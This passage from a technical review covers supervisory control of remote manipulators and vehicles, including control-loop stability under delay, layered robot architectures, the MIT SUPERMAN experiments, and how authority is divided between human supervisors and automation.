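where *e* is the error, *τ* the delay of the person's eyes, brain and muscles, and *ω*꜀ the crossover frequency, which expresses how vigorously the pair corrects errors. This is the outer loop of the undersea vehicle with a delay added and *ω*꜀ in place of *k*. The loop becomes unstable when *ω*꜀ times *τ* exceeds about 1.57, so a person with a delay of 0.3 seconds cannot push *ω*꜀ above roughly 5 per second.

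The formula also indicates how each step of automation changes the pilot's job. When the stick commands only a tilt, the pilot has to respond to both speed and distance from the target, and start braking before arrival. Automating the velocity loop lets the stick command a speed, so the pilot can move it in proportion to the distance and no longer has to anticipate. If the automation also holds the position, the pilot only has to choose it.

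The main result was that crossover models could be extended to tasks with several loops, including behaviour that depends less on feedback. Operators sometimes used preview, acting on what they could see coming, and sometimes precognitive control, in which a person carries out a practised movement as a whole. Hess and McNally also found that people could control the helicopter time-optimally. In an idealised case, the fastest way to move 20 metres with an acceleration limit of 1 metre per second squared is to accelerate fully for half the distance and brake fully for the rest, which takes about 9 seconds. A rule such as *r* = −*ky* would never produce that pattern, so people in an outer loop can do better than the simple equations, at least in a task they know well.

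In the earlier *Multiloop Manual Control of Dynamic Systems*, Hess and McNally (1984) extended a technique for describing how operators rate the difficulty of a task numerically. Such ratings are needed because making a task easier does not always improve performance. In another simulation, pilots flew with six levels of autopilot assistance, from none to automatic holding of heading and altitude, while a forced-pace second task added to their workload. More assistance made the flying less demanding and the system more stable, but it did not consistently reduce position errors below those of manual flight with a highly quickened display, which shows the pilot where the present motion is leading. A better display can apparently provide some of the accuracy that one might expect from automating another loop.

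In both experiments people steered, at least in the less automated conditions. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how automating an inner loop affects the person just outside it, but weaker evidence about a supervisor who checks the system every ten minutes.

### More than two levels

Each step of automation in the helicopter study adds a loop below the person. Sheridan and Hennessy expect this in general and write that the structure "may be recursive", with further levels of computers supervising computers. An airliner's flight management system sends steering targets to the autopilot, which sends positions to small servo controllers that move the control surfaces. The autopilot supervises the servo controllers and is itself a TIS for the flight management system.

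The test for whether two neighbouring levels are separate is that control passes between them in only one direction. The result is less clear when feedback arrives as a physical force. If a remote arm hits a pipe and the operator's hand controller pushes back, the push informs the operator but may also move the operator's hand and so change the next command. If it does, control passes both ways, at least for a moment.

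Rasmussen and Lind, whose analysis Sheridan and Hennessy adopt, describe levels by their content. The level above supplies the goals and specifications that explain a decision, and the level below supplies the resources for carrying it out and limits what can be done. For example, an autopilot banks the aircraft because the flight management system has commanded a new heading, and it can bank only as far as the control surfaces allow.

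A person can also enter this hierarchy below the top. *Bilevel Shared Control for Teleoperators* (Hayati and Venkataraman, 1992), a NASA patent for controlling robots in space, starts from a hierarchy with any number of levels, numbered upwards from 0, in which a human operator and an automatic planner can each send commands to several levels. If both send commands to level *i*, then every level from 0 to *i* comes under shared control. The patent's own design has two levels. The task level generates commands for motion and force, and the execution level below it makes the robot follow them. The execution level works in the same way whether a command comes from the planner, the person or a mixture of both. This makes recursion practical, because a controller that needs only a set point in the right format can accept one from any source above it.

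Adding levels makes the top level respond more slowly. Suppose the bottom loop of a robot responds in 10 milliseconds and five levels sit above it. If each level is four times slower than the one below, the top level responds in about 10 seconds. If each is ten times slower, it takes almost 17 minutes. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore count both the number of levels and the time that information or control takes to reach its destination as sources of complexity.

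In the late 1980s, James Albus and colleagues at the US National Bureau of Standards developed a hierarchy of about this depth called NASREM, the NASA/NBS Standard Reference Model, for a robot that would help assemble and service the space station. The highest of its six levels plans a whole service mission, and the next plans the work in a single service bay. The task level breaks a job on one object, such as replacing a module, into elementary moves. The elementary-move level finds obstacle-free paths, the "primitive" level computes smooth trajectories along them, and the servo level drives the joints. In Albus's wider theory of such hierarchies, each step up lengthens the planning horizon roughly tenfold.

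Every level of NASREM also has three parts. One interprets sensor data, another maintains a model of the world at that level of detail, and the third breaks the task into subtasks for the level below. An operator interface connects to all six levels, so a person can take over a mission plan or a single joint. In Sheridan's scheme, by contrast, the HIS sits on top of the TIS.

### Layers without a central planner

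NASREM relies on world models and plans that pass from level to level. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT (not the T. L. Brooks who built SUPERMAN), had already challenged that approach in 1986. Many mobile robots of the time handled sensing, modelling, planning and movement in a fixed sequence. They could not act until the data had passed through every stage, and a fault in any stage could stop them.

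Brooks proposed dividing a robot's control system by behaviour. In his subsumption architecture, each layer connects sensors to motors and runs all the time. The lowest layer of his first robot kept it from hitting things. A second layer made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could see. Higher layers could read signals inside lower ones and replace some of them. The robot had no central planner or overall map, and it could still avoid obstacles if a higher layer failed. Jonathan Connell later built a robot called Herbert on similar lines at MIT, which roamed the offices and collected empty drink cans.

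The objection is strong against the idea that layers need a planner at the top. It does not weaken the case for a fast loop at the equipment, since subsumption depends on such loops even more than NASREM does. Subsumption also passes Sheridan and Hennessy's test for levels, because higher layers override lower ones and not the reverse. The argument about relative speed applies only partly to subsumption. A steering loop has to be faster than the wandering layer that gives it a heading, but a higher layer that replaces the motor command outright has no inner loop to wait for.

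Critics doubted how far the approach would go. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied in 1991 that many human activities depend on things that are absent or have not happened yet, and that a creature without concepts or internal models could not manage them. A sensor is enough to avoid a chair, but deciding today which tools to pack for a repair tomorrow requires some representation of the repair. The layers also lose much of their intended independence, because higher layers connect to the internals of lower ones and a change to a lower layer can disrupt everything above it.

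Around 1990, several groups of roboticists combined the two approaches in three-layer architectures. A controller at the bottom links sensors closely to motors, much as Brooks recommended. A sequencer in the middle chooses which behaviour to run next and what to do if it fails. A deliberator at the top does the slow work of planning. Erann Gat, who developed one of these systems at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, distinguished the layers by their use of memory. The controller stores little or nothing, the sequencer stores what has happened, and the deliberator works with predictions about the future. NASREM repeats the same three-part structure at all six levels, whereas a three-layer robot uses different methods in each layer.

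The designers also disagreed about which layer should be in control. In some three-layer systems, the planner gives the sequencer its tasks. In Gat's ATLANTIS, the sequencer starts the planner when it needs a plan and treats the result as advice. By the one-way test, that planner is not a superior level. It corresponds to Sheridan's decision aid, which also makes recommendations but does not give commands.

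In supervisory control, the person can do the planning, so the dispute over planners matters less than it seems to. NASA's Sojourner rover, which landed on Mars in 1997, worked roughly this way. Operators on Earth chose points for it to drive to, usually once a Martian day, and the rover steered around rocks on its own. It needed very little planning between the operators' goals and its own reactive control.

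### A slow model and a fast model in one robot

Recent robots use learned models for both the human-interactive and the task-interactive roles. Helix, which the American company Figure announced in February 2025 for its humanoid robots, has two neural networks. The larger one, with 7 billion parameters, takes in camera images, the robot's state and a spoken or written request, and updates its output 7 to 9 times a second. The smaller one, with 80 million parameters, controls the upper body, including the fingers, 200 times a second. At the rates Figure reports, the fast network produces about 25 commands for every update from the slow one.

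That is well above the factor of four in the undersea example, but the two figures measure different things. The factor of four compares how quickly two loops correct errors, while an update rate is only how often a network produces an output. An arm may take much longer than a two-hundredth of a second to reach the commanded position.

Because the two networks run at different speeds, in operation the fast one works with fresh camera images but slightly outdated output from the slow one. Figure therefore trained them with a matching time offset, so that the fast network learned to use older guidance.

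The division resembles an HIS above a TIS, since the upper network interprets a person's request and the lower one acts on the sensors. However, the upper network sends the lower one a list of numbers whose meaning the networks learned during training. Nobody can check these numbers the way a supervisor can read a set point of 100 centimetres and see that it is wrong, so the supervisor has to judge the command by watching the robot move.

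## Why the fast loop is closed at the task

The undersea vehicle in the earlier example stopped without overshoot because its inner loop was four times faster than the loop around it. Delay limits how fast either loop can be. In a loop that runs through a distant supervisor, signals must travel both ways before a correction takes effect. A loop inside a TIS avoids this travel time, which can make the local loop about 60 times faster for an arm on the Moon.

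### The speed limit that delay imposes

Suppose an operator on Earth slides a robot arm on the Moon along a rail. The command sets the arm's speed, so the arm is an integrating process, which means that its position adds up all its past speeds. Let *y* be the distance from the target, *K* the speed commanded per unit of distance, and *T* the round-trip delay between sending a command and seeing its effect. With a perfectly attentive operator, the loop follows

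*y*′(*t*) = −*K* × *y*(*t* − *T*)

This has the same form as the crossover model of the helicopter pilot, with the signal's travel time in place of the pilot's own delay. To find where the loop becomes unstable, look for a swing that neither grows nor fades, *y* = cos(*ωt*). Substituting it gives

*ω* sin(*ωt*) = *K* cos(*ωt* − *ωT*)

The two sides agree at every moment if *ωT* = π/2, which turns the cosine into a sine, and *ω* = *K*. The swing therefore persists when *KT* = π/2. With a lower gain or a shorter delay it dies away, so the loop is stable only if

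*KT* < π/2

At the limit, one full swing takes 4*T*. The arm moves fastest as it passes the target because it is then carrying out a command that suited its position a quarter of a swing earlier.

Sheridan puts a signal's round trip to the Moon at about 3 seconds. A reasonable value for a loop at the site is 0.05 seconds, which *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation with Compensation for Moving Target* gives as the sampling interval of an experimental computer-controlled arm. The full delay is somewhat longer because the calculation and the motors also take time.

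Engineers keep well below the stability limit. They measure the distance from it as a phase margin, the extra lag that the loop could tolerate, expressed as an angle. A loop is on the verge of instability when its total lag reaches 180 degrees, or π radians, at the frequency where its gain is 1. In this loop that frequency is *K*. The integrating process contributes a lag of π/2 and the delay contributes *KT*, which leaves a margin of π/2 − *KT*. Setting the margin to 60 degrees, or π/3, gives

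*K* = π/(6*T*)

| | Loop through an operator on Earth | Loop at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip delay | 3 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| Highest stable gain | 0.52 per second | 31 per second |
| Gain at a 60-degree margin | 0.17 per second | 10.5 per second |
| Time constant, 1/*K* | 5.7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Time until the arm first reaches the target | 7.4 seconds | 0.12 seconds |

Both loops overshoot by about 6 percent of the initial distance. The right-hand column assumes an arm that can change speed within a few hundredths of a second. A heavy arm takes longer, and its inertia then sets the limit.

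The operator on Earth can therefore keep the arm stable by correcting gently, but gentle correction leaves a larger error when something pushes the arm away from the target. If the arm drifts at a steady speed *d*, the error settles at *d*/*K*, where the correction cancels the drift. With a drift of 5 centimetres a second, the error is 29 centimetres when the loop is closed through the operator and half a centimetre when it is closed at the site.

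An undersea vehicle that communicates by sound instead of cable has similar delays over much shorter distances. *Superman*, Brooks and Sheridan's full 1979 report on the MIT manipulator system, takes the speed of sound in water as 1,600 metres a second, so a signal needs 3 seconds to travel to a depth of 2,400 metres and back. The report gives the acoustic link a capacity of 30,000 bits a second, compared with 300,000 for a coaxial cable and 3 million for an optical fibre. At that rate, a picture of 128 by 128 points with 4 bits each takes about 2 more seconds to arrive. This raises the total delay to 5 seconds and the time constant at the same phase margin to 9.5 seconds.

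### Working with the delay

According to the equations, an operator can avoid the instability that delay causes by correcting slowly enough, although Sheridan has described supervisory control as the only way to avoid it. In Ferrell's experiments of the 1960s, operators of a simple remote arm with delays of up to about 3 seconds found a faster method by themselves, called move-and-wait. They made a movement without relying on feedback, stopped until the screen showed its result, and then made the next one.

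Each movement lands some distance from the target, but closer than the one before. If the remaining error after each movement is a fraction *q* of the previous error, then

*y*ₙₑₓₜ = *q* × *y*

The errors shrink whenever *q* lies between −1 and 1. This condition does not depend on the delay, because the operator never corrects from an outdated picture. With *q* at 0.25, four movements bring an arm from 20 centimetres away to within a millimetre of its target.

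The delay does lengthen the task. With a delay of *T* seconds, a task that takes *M* seconds of movement and *N* separate moves takes roughly *M* + *NT* seconds. For example, a task with 8 seconds of movement in 8 moves takes 32 seconds with a 3-second delay, four times as long as it would take without the delay. This is in line with earlier experiments by Ferrell, Black, Starr, Hill and others, which Brooks and Sheridan cite, where delay raised completion times by a factor of four or more.

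In the early 1970s, Soviet drivers worked under such conditions for months, steering the two Lunokhod rovers across the Moon from Earth using still pictures that arrived several seconds apart. Lunokhod 2 travelled about 39 kilometres. This way of driving works because rocks and craters stay in place while the driver waits. An arm that touches something is harder to control. Suppose it moves at 1 centimetre a second into a pipe that resists with 10 newtons for every millimetre. If the stop command takes 3 seconds to arrive, the force reaches 300 newtons, but with a local delay of 0.05 seconds it reaches only 5 newtons.

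A predictor display removes much of the waiting. It runs a model of the remote device without delay and draws the predicted position over the latest picture, so the operator steers the prediction. Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* proposes superimposing such a prediction on slow video or sonar pictures. In simulations, operators achieved good control in conditions where it was otherwise "practically impossible".

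The mathematics explains why it works. Let *m*(*t*) be the position on the delayed picture and *U*(*t*) the total motion commanded so far. The computer adds the motion that the operator has commanded during the last *T* seconds, which the picture does not yet include:

*p*(*t*) = *m*(*t*) + *U*(*t*) − *U*(*t* − *T*)

If the arm moves exactly as commanded, *m*(*t*) and *U*(*t* − *T*) change together and cancel. The predicted position *p* then changes at whatever speed the operator is commanding at that moment. An operator who commands −*Kp* gets

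*p*′ = −*Kp*

This loop contains no delay and is stable at any positive gain.

The prediction is less useful against events that the model does not include. With an unmodelled drift at speed *d*, the actual error settles at

*d*/*K* + *dT*

A high gain shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, at 15 centimetres for a drift of 5 centimetres a second and a delay of 3 seconds. A better model could estimate a steady current and allow for it, but a sudden surge would still move the vehicle for 3 seconds before any correction from the surface took effect.

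A third method addresses force feedback, where delay does the most harm. When a remote arm pushes on the operator's hand, a late push moves the hand and so creates a command the operator didn't intend. Ferrell found that operators could use delayed force if they felt it in the hand that was not controlling the arm. In 1989 Robert Anderson and Mark Spong showed how to keep a system with delayed force feedback stable when the same hand gives the command and feels the force. Günter Niemeyer and Jean-Jacques Slotine developed the idea further in 1991.

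Their methods rely on passivity. A passive device, such as a spring, can return energy that somebody has put into it but cannot produce any of its own. If a link simply transmits velocity one way and force the other, the delay can make it deliver more energy than it receives, and this energy feeds the oscillation. Niemeyer and Slotine's version transmits two combinations of velocity *v* and force *F*, called wave variables:

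*s*₊ = (*bv* + *F*)/√(2*b*)

*s*₋ = (*bv* − *F*)/√(2*b*)

One travels to the arm and the other returns. The constant *b* sets the balance between velocity and force. Multiplying out the squares shows that the power entering the link is

*Fv* = ½(*s*₊² − *s*₋²)

The energy stored in the link is then half the sum of the squares of all the waves still in transit. This energy is never negative, so the link is passive for any constant delay. The whole system is stable if the arm, the environment and the person's behavior are also passive.

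Stability of this kind makes contact feel soft. For slow movements, a link with a one-way delay *τ* feels like a spring of stiffness *b*/*τ* when the arm presses against a wall, and like a mass of *bτ* when the arm moves freely. If *τ* is 1.5 seconds and *b* is 20 newton-seconds per metre, a steel wall feels like a spring of 13 newtons per metre. The operator could push 10 centimetres into it and feel only 1.3 newtons. Raising *b* makes the wall feel firmer but also makes the free arm feel heavier, and the arm already feels like 30 kilograms at this setting. Niemeyer describes computer networks as a recent addition to telerobotics. Their delay often varies, and the simple proof above does not cover a varying delay, so designers need further safeguards.

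Sheridan's claim is therefore too strong. Move-and-wait was already in use before he and Ferrell proposed supervisory control for remote arms, and passivity methods later stabilised even force feedback. But with all three methods, a correction from Earth cannot begin to counter an unexpected event on the Moon until news of it has reached Earth and the command has travelled back, so only a controller at the site can react sooner.

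The methods also combine well with local control. In 1993, engineers at the German aerospace centre DLR operated an arm called ROTEX aboard a space shuttle with a round-trip delay of about 6 seconds. Operators on the ground worked with a predictive simulation of the arm, while the real arm used sensors in its gripper to correct small errors on board.

### Local reflexes without a long delay

Hill and Bliss found an advantage for programmed control even when they added no delay. One reason is that a person in the loop is slow. With a human delay of 0.3 seconds and the same phase margin of 60 degrees, the loop through the person has a time constant of about 0.6 seconds, six times that of the site loop. The body's local loops have the same speed advantage. The spinal cord starts to correct an unexpected muscle stretch well before the person can respond deliberately.

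A local loop can also use measurements that a person would find hard to use. A computer can easily compare the force at a wrist or the torque in a joint with a limit many times a second, and it can monitor all the joints at once. A person has to feel the force or torque through a hand controller or watch a meter.

Brooks and Sheridan add that the supervisor may lose sight of the task because mud clouds the water, the television picture deteriorates or the link fails. They recommend that the vehicle then be able to take simple actions by itself, such as continuing the task, stopping or returning to the surface. They expect that if the link worked perfectly and instantly, the vehicle would need very little autonomy, mainly simple routines such as fetching and replacing tools.

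Another reason to close the fast loop at the task is that the target may move. When a vehicle bobs beside a wellhead, an operator turning a valve also has to compensate for the bobbing. The experimental system in *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation with Compensation for Moving Target* automatically moved the remote arm to follow a target on a moving table. The operator still did the manipulation, but could concentrate on the motion of the hand relative to the object.

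### The nut-removal program in SUPERMAN

SUPERMAN used an Argonne National Laboratory electric arm with six rotating joints and a gripper. The operator held a matching arm, the master, and the arm at the task, the slave, copied its position. An Interdata 70 computer with 64 kilobytes of memory could take over the slave. The operator taught the computer by moving the arm, pressing dedicated buttons and turning a dial to enter quantities such as force.

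The table below shows how the person and the computer divided the work in the nut-removal program. The person supplied the items in the middle column when writing or starting the program, and the computer determined those in the right-hand column while running it.

| Step | Supplied by the person | Determined by the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Hand on the nut and a press of the button | Arm positions that fit this nut's location and angle |
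| Grasp | Gripping force | Signals to the gripper's motor |
| Turn | A half turn, demonstrated with the arm | Speed and timing of each joint |
| Pull | Direction and distance | Signals to the joints |
| Test the force | Threshold | Whether the force exceeds the threshold |
| Branch | Where each result leads | Which branch applies |
| Repeat | The order to return, release and start again | Number of repetitions |

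For this program the person declared the recorded positions to be relative, so that it would work on nuts in other places. The computer stored each position as a 4-by-4 matrix that combines location and orientation. If *H*₁ is the hand's starting position when the person taught the program, *P* a later position in the demonstration, and *H*₂ the starting position at a new nut, the corresponding new position is

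*P*ₙₑᵥ = *H*₂*H*₁⁻¹*P*

The product *H*₁⁻¹*P* expresses *P* relative to the original starting position, and *H*₂ applies that relationship to the new nut. The person still had to find the nut and line up the hand with it. Brooks and Sheridan expected computer vision to remain too complicated and unreliable to do this for many years.

For the half turn, the computer calculated how long the slowest joint would need and gave every joint the same time *D*. Each joint angle *θ* then followed a cubic curve that begins and ends at rest:

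*θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ + (*θ*₁ − *θ*₀)(3*x*² − 2*x*³), where *x* = *t*/*D*

The next step was the pull. The arm had no force sensor in its wrist, so the computer estimated the force from the difference between the commanded and actual joint positions. This worked because the control rule acted like a spring, producing torque in proportion to the position error, so the error could be used to measure the torque. Brooks and Sheridan therefore left out the integral term, which would have kept increasing the torque until the error disappeared and could no longer be used to measure it.

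The force limit was 100 in the machine's own units. If the force was above the limit, the computer moved the hand back to where the pull had begun, opened the gripper and returned the hand to the starting position for another half turn. If the force was below the limit, the program ended. The operator could also press a button while the program ran to switch it to a different branch.

The computer therefore decided when the nut was free, but only using a test that a person had written in advance. If the threshold was too low, friction could keep the arm turning a nut that had already come loose. If the hand slipped off the nut, the pull would also meet little resistance, and the program would end as though it had succeeded.

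Another program for tightening bolts checked for more outcomes. High resistance during the first turn indicated crossed threads. If the bolt then came away easily when the arm pulled, the threads had not engaged. Otherwise the computer kept turning the bolt until the torque reached a set level. All of these decisions depended on forces at the hand, and the program could make them without the operator having to interpret a television picture.

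The operator could also join programs. A second program carried an object to a box, dropped it in and returned. Its positions were absolute because the box stayed in the same place relative to the arm. After joining the two programs, the operator could place the hand on a nut, press one button and get control back when the nut was in the box.

### When the operator's arm and the machine's arm disagree

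During a program, the slave moved while the computer kept the master still, so the two arms were usually in different positions if the operator suddenly took over. Connecting them directly would have made the slave jump to match the master. A pilot who disconnects an autopilot does not face this problem when the stick commands a rate of change, because a centred stick commands no change.

The master could in principle follow the slave during the program, but Brooks and Sheridan rejected this because some movements were too complicated for a person's hand to follow. Instead, SUPERMAN preserved the difference at the moment of takeover and then gradually removed it. If *x*ₘ and *x*ₛ are the positions of the master and slave, and *c* the remaining offset, then

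*x*ₛ = *x*ₘ + *c*

Suppose the offset is 12 centimetres and the computer reduces it by 3 centimetres a second. The arms match after 4 seconds, but until then the slave creeps at 3 centimetres a second even if the operator's hand is still. A faster correction would end the mismatch sooner but cause a more noticeable disturbance.

A mismatch between the joints can also make the slave move in an unexpected direction. Brooks and Sheridan proposed an incompatibility index for this effect. If *φ* is the angle between the movement that the operator expects and the one on the screen, then

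*I* = *φ*/180°

They suggested that operators could compensate up to an index of ¼, or 45 degrees, and would lose control beyond it. They based this limit on their impressions during the takeover experiments and on earlier work by Jean Vertut, who had rotated the master arm relative to the slave. They did not test it separately.

In the takeover experiments, two participants each watched the slave arm draw an unpredictable path with a pen. When the pen entered a marked circle, they took control and steered quickly and accurately around an imaginary wall. Each did this three times with a joystick that set the arm's speed and three times with the master arm and a fading offset. Takeovers with the joystick took 2 seconds longer on average and were less accurate at the end of the path. Both participants preferred the master arm for taking over but wanted the joystick available as well. Switching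 to the joystick could help when the arms were far apart, because it avoids the mismatch between them.

These results support gradual correction as workable, though two people are too few to establish the best speed. Brooks and Sheridan chose the speed they used by adjusting it until the participants felt comfortable. In the finished system, the operator could press a button to remove a large offset faster. When a program ended normally, the slave first returned to its starting position, where it matched the master again.

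### Supervisory control against four kinds of manual control

The main MIT experiments compared SUPERMAN's programs with direct control in six tasks. Participants fetched a tool from a rack, put it back, removed a nut, sorted 13 blocks into two buckets by size, opened or closed a valve, and filled a bucket with plastic beads that stood in for seabed soil. They watched the arm on television, with one or two camera views.

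The operator could control the arm manually in four modes. In switch control, each joint or direction of movement had its own switch, which moved the arm at a set speed. In joystick control, the speed depended on how far the operator pushed the stick. The other two modes used a master–slave arm, one with force feedback and one without. Under supervisory control, the operator used one of these modes to position the arm where necessary, and the computer then carried out the prepared parts of the task.

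Brooks himself was the experienced participant, with more than 200 hours of practice on manipulators. Four others trained for about 20 hours on average, and two relatively untrained people had 3 hours each. Three participants performed each of the first four tasks, but only one performed the valve and digging tasks. Each participant repeated a task five times under each condition. One of the trained participants was faster than Brooks after five minutes of practice and made fewer errors.

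A full set of conditions would have required 1,120 runs. Brooks and Sheridan reduced this to 680 by dividing the total time into two parts:

total time = time to position the arm + time to perform the task

For the nut and valve tasks, the experimenters timed people positioning the arm by hand, then added the constant time the computer took to run the program. They did not run these two tasks from start to finish under supervisory control in every condition. The calculation is reasonable if people take just as long to position the arm when they know the computer will do the rest.

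| Task | Manual modes faster than supervisory control | Errors under supervisory control |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a tool | Master–slave with force feedback | Slightly fewer than with force feedback, and fewer than in the other modes |
| Returning a tool | Master–slave with force feedback | Fewer than in the modes without force feedback |
| Removing a nut | Master–slave with force feedback | Fewer than in all manual modes |
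| Sorting blocks | Master–slave with and without force feedback | Fewer, though operators sometimes pressed the button for the wrong bucket |
| Turning a valve | None with one camera view; at least the force-feedback arm with two | Fewer than in all manual modes |
| Digging | Master–slave with and without force feedback | None |

In the abstract of the full report, Brooks and Sheridan conclude that supervisory control improved on every manual mode except the master–slave arm with force feedback. But on individual tasks, the arm without force feedback was also faster than the computer at sorting blocks and digging, and the computer was faster than every manual mode in the valve task with one view. The valve result comes from one participant, and they did not test differences between the modes for statistical significance.

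The pattern fits what each task requires. Force feedback matters when an operator seats a tool on two small pins or checks whether a nut has come free, but it matters little in picking up a block, so the simpler master–slave arm was quick enough for that. Switches and joysticks were slow at most tasks because the operator had to build up a complicated movement from simpler ones. Supervisory control helped most in fetching and returning tools, which needed only a button press because the rack stood in a known place.

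Although the force-feedback arm was faster, Brooks and Sheridan point out in their shorter paper on the experiments that the computer could in theory copy a person's best movement and be at least as fast. In practice, the computer spent time on coordinate calculations and sensor tests, and its movements were rigid, while people adapted and combined theirs as they went. A faster processor would reduce the time spent on calculations and tests but would not make the movements less rigid.

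The untrained participants gained more from supervisory control than the trained ones did. In the manual experiments, participants complained of tiredness and boredom and took breaks between runs, but they did the supervisory runs one after another without such complaints. This difference in schedule was accidental, so it only suggests that supervisory control would be less tiring over a long shift.

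Brooks and Sheridan also examined a hypothesis by Sheridan and Verplank, who expected supervisory control to be slower than manual control for simple tasks and faster above some level of complexity. The results neither confirmed nor refuted it. The order of the tasks by complexity depended on which manual mode was used, so the relationship was more complicated than a single crossing point.

None of these runs included a communication delay, although the computer could simulate one of up to 6 seconds. Brooks and Sheridan regarded the experiments as a best case for manual control and predicted that delay or poor pictures would increase the computer's advantage. This is likely, particularly for the force-feedback arm, whose advantage depends on the operator feeling contact as it happens. However, the experiments are evidence for the value of local control only when the connection is good.

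### Two computers at two sites

SUPERMAN used one computer to communicate with the operator and control the arm. These two jobs can also be split between two computers, as in a drawing by Brooks and Sheridan that places a local computer (the HIS) beside the operator and a remote computer (the TIS) beside the arm.

At about the same time, engineers at the US Naval Ocean Systems Center were developing a supervisory-controlled arm for a free-swimming submersible, using the same arrangement, with one computer on the surface and another aboard. Sheridan's group at MIT carried out related research. A free-swimming vehicle particularly needs the computer aboard because it communicates by sound, which brings back the delay and limited bandwidth. A cable can carry clear pictures quickly, but its weight and drag restrict the vehicle's movement.

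A short instruction suits that channel. At 30,000 bits a second, a 300-bit command takes a hundredth of a second to transmit, compared with 2 seconds for the small picture in the earlier example. The command still needs 1.5 seconds to travel down 2,400 metres of water, but the operator waits for this only once per instruction, instead of once per movement of the arm as under move-and-wait.

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed a similar system for space. *UMI*, a conference paper, describes an operator interface and the software that carried out tasks on JPL's Telerobot. The robot had two arms for the work and a third for positioning cameras. The operator chose basic actions, filled in their settings and could store several as a sequence to run on a graphic simulator or on the robot. The operator could also use two hand controllers with force feedback to move the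 arms directly or share control with the computer.

In the early 1990s, Paul Backes and colleagues at JPL designed a version with separate local and remote sites. Computers suitable for spaceflight were limited, so the remote site handled only what had to be done there. Software at that site interpreted commands from the operator's site, controlled the arm's motion and contact forces, monitored its progress and carried out reflex movements when something went wrong. More demanding work, such as planning and graphics, could stay on the ground, where computing was easier to provide and a few seconds' delay mattered less.

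## Where authority sits

A computer that carries out reflexes beside a remote arm responds to some problems before anyone at the operator's site knows of them. If authority means the power to settle what a system does, the supervisor does not hold all of it. Authority includes at least four powers: setting goals, choosing how to reach them, overriding another party's action by substituting a different one, and refusing to carry out a command.

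| Power | Supervisor | HIS | TIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Chooses what the process should achieve | Turns the goal into subgoals | Takes subgoals as given, apart from safety goals that its designers built in |
| Choosing the means | Specifies as much of the method as seems useful | Chooses the order and timing of subgoals | Chooses every signal to the actuators |
| Overriding | Can stop the TIS or operate the equipment directly | Can replace a subgoal that the TIS is pursuing | Can act against a command only if it has a protective function |
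| Refusing | Can ignore advice | Can reject an invalid command | Can reject a subgoal outside its limits |

In the earlier example of 20 water tanks, the TIS at the 90-centimetre tank could refuse the order to hold 100 centimetres and keep its old set point. If the supervisor opened the valve by hand and the TIS closed it again at 88 centimetres, the TIS would be overriding the supervisor.

A TIS can reject a subgoal without breaking Sheridan and Hennessy's rule that control passes in only one direction between levels, because it gives the HIS no command in return. An override by the TIS fits the rule less well, because the supervisor temporarily cannot direct the TIS, even though the TIS still cannot direct the supervisor.

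The person responsible for the outcome does not always hold these powers. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett objects to designs that let the automation choose its actions while a person remains responsible for a safe outcome. She argues that people can delegate the choice of means but not that responsibility.

### What a blanket authorization hands over

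A TIS works under "blanket authorization", which is advance approval of a rule. It needs no further approval for any action that follows from that rule. For example, a set point of 100 centimetres authorises every valve movement that the control program computes from it.

Suppose the TIS makes a decision every *Δ* seconds, and the supervisor needs *R* seconds to notice something, choose a correction and get it to the equipment. The number of decisions that take effect before the supervisor can change any of them is about

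*R*/*Δ*

The computer controlling the arm on the Moon makes a decision every 0.05 seconds, so it makes 80 decisions during the 3 seconds of signal delay and the 1 second the operator takes to respond. If a tank's gauge gives ten readings a second and its supervisor looks every ten minutes, the computer can make as many as 6,000 decisions between looks.

A person who delegates a loop therefore gives up the individual decisions inside it. The supervisor can still choose the rule, change it later or stop the machine, but stopping it helps only if *R* is shorter than the time an action takes to do irreversible harm. The ten-level scale of automation, which ranks arrangements by who decides, includes a level at which the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. If that time is shorter than *R*, the person cannot veto the action in time.

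### Trading and sharing control

In 1978 Sheridan and his colleagues distinguished two ways for a person and a computer to divide the work. In sharing control, both act on the same task at the same time. In trading control, one hands the task over to the other completely, and a supervisor who intervenes is trading it back. The computer can play two roles in each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Role of the computer | Effect | Example |
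|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Extending | The person achieves more than would normally be possible | Power steering |
| Sharing | Relieving | The person's work becomes easier | A lane-keeping system that adds torque to the steering wheel |
| Trading | Backing up | The computer is ready to take over if the person fails | Emergency braking when the driver does not brake |
| Trading | Replacing | The computer does the whole task | An autopilot in cruise |

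Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the two examples of sharing and points out that extension can also work the other way. On some aircraft, a pilot who finds the autopilot's manoeuvre too weak can add force without disconnecting the autopilot. He also counts partitioning as a form of sharing, as when a driver steers and the computer controls the speed. This is sharing if the task is defined as driving, but trading if it is defined as speed control, which the driver has handed over to the computer.

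Airline crews trade control of parts of the flying with the automation several times on a normal flight. According to Inagaki, pilots usually control both the path over the ground and the height during takeoff. They may hand over the height in the climb and both in cruise, then take one back for the descent. The choice of means passes back and forth, but the crew keeps control of the goal, which is the destination. A computer in the backup role also needs the authority to act when the person has not asked it to.

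### The case for final human authority

Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, and other researchers made final human authority a principle of what they called human-centred automation. The argument for it has three premises: only the person knows the full goals, the person can learn the relevant state of the process in time, and the person can act in time. If all three hold for a decision, the person should be able to overrule the computer.

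Sheridan and Hennessy support the first premise. They report a general belief in 1984 that human supervisors were far better than computers at finding the best course in unusual circumstances, partly because nobody could express all the criteria as numbers. For instance, a captain may accept a rough landing to get a sick passenger to hospital, but no program specifies how to weigh the passenger's need against the roughness of the landing.

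The conclusion also depends on people using their final authority well, which they do not always do. Sheridan and Hennessy cite work by Wood in which relative novices handed a task to a computer even though available evidence showed that they could do it better and faster themselves. In experiments that Inagaki reviews, tired people made the opposite mistake and left automation off when they should have used it. Other experiments in his review favoured human choice in one setting and automatic switching in another, where the workload could rise suddenly. William Rouse, an early researcher on automation that adapts to its user, noted that people who most need help may have the least capacity left to manage it.

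The premises have to pass for each decision separately, since a person may have ample time for one and none for another.

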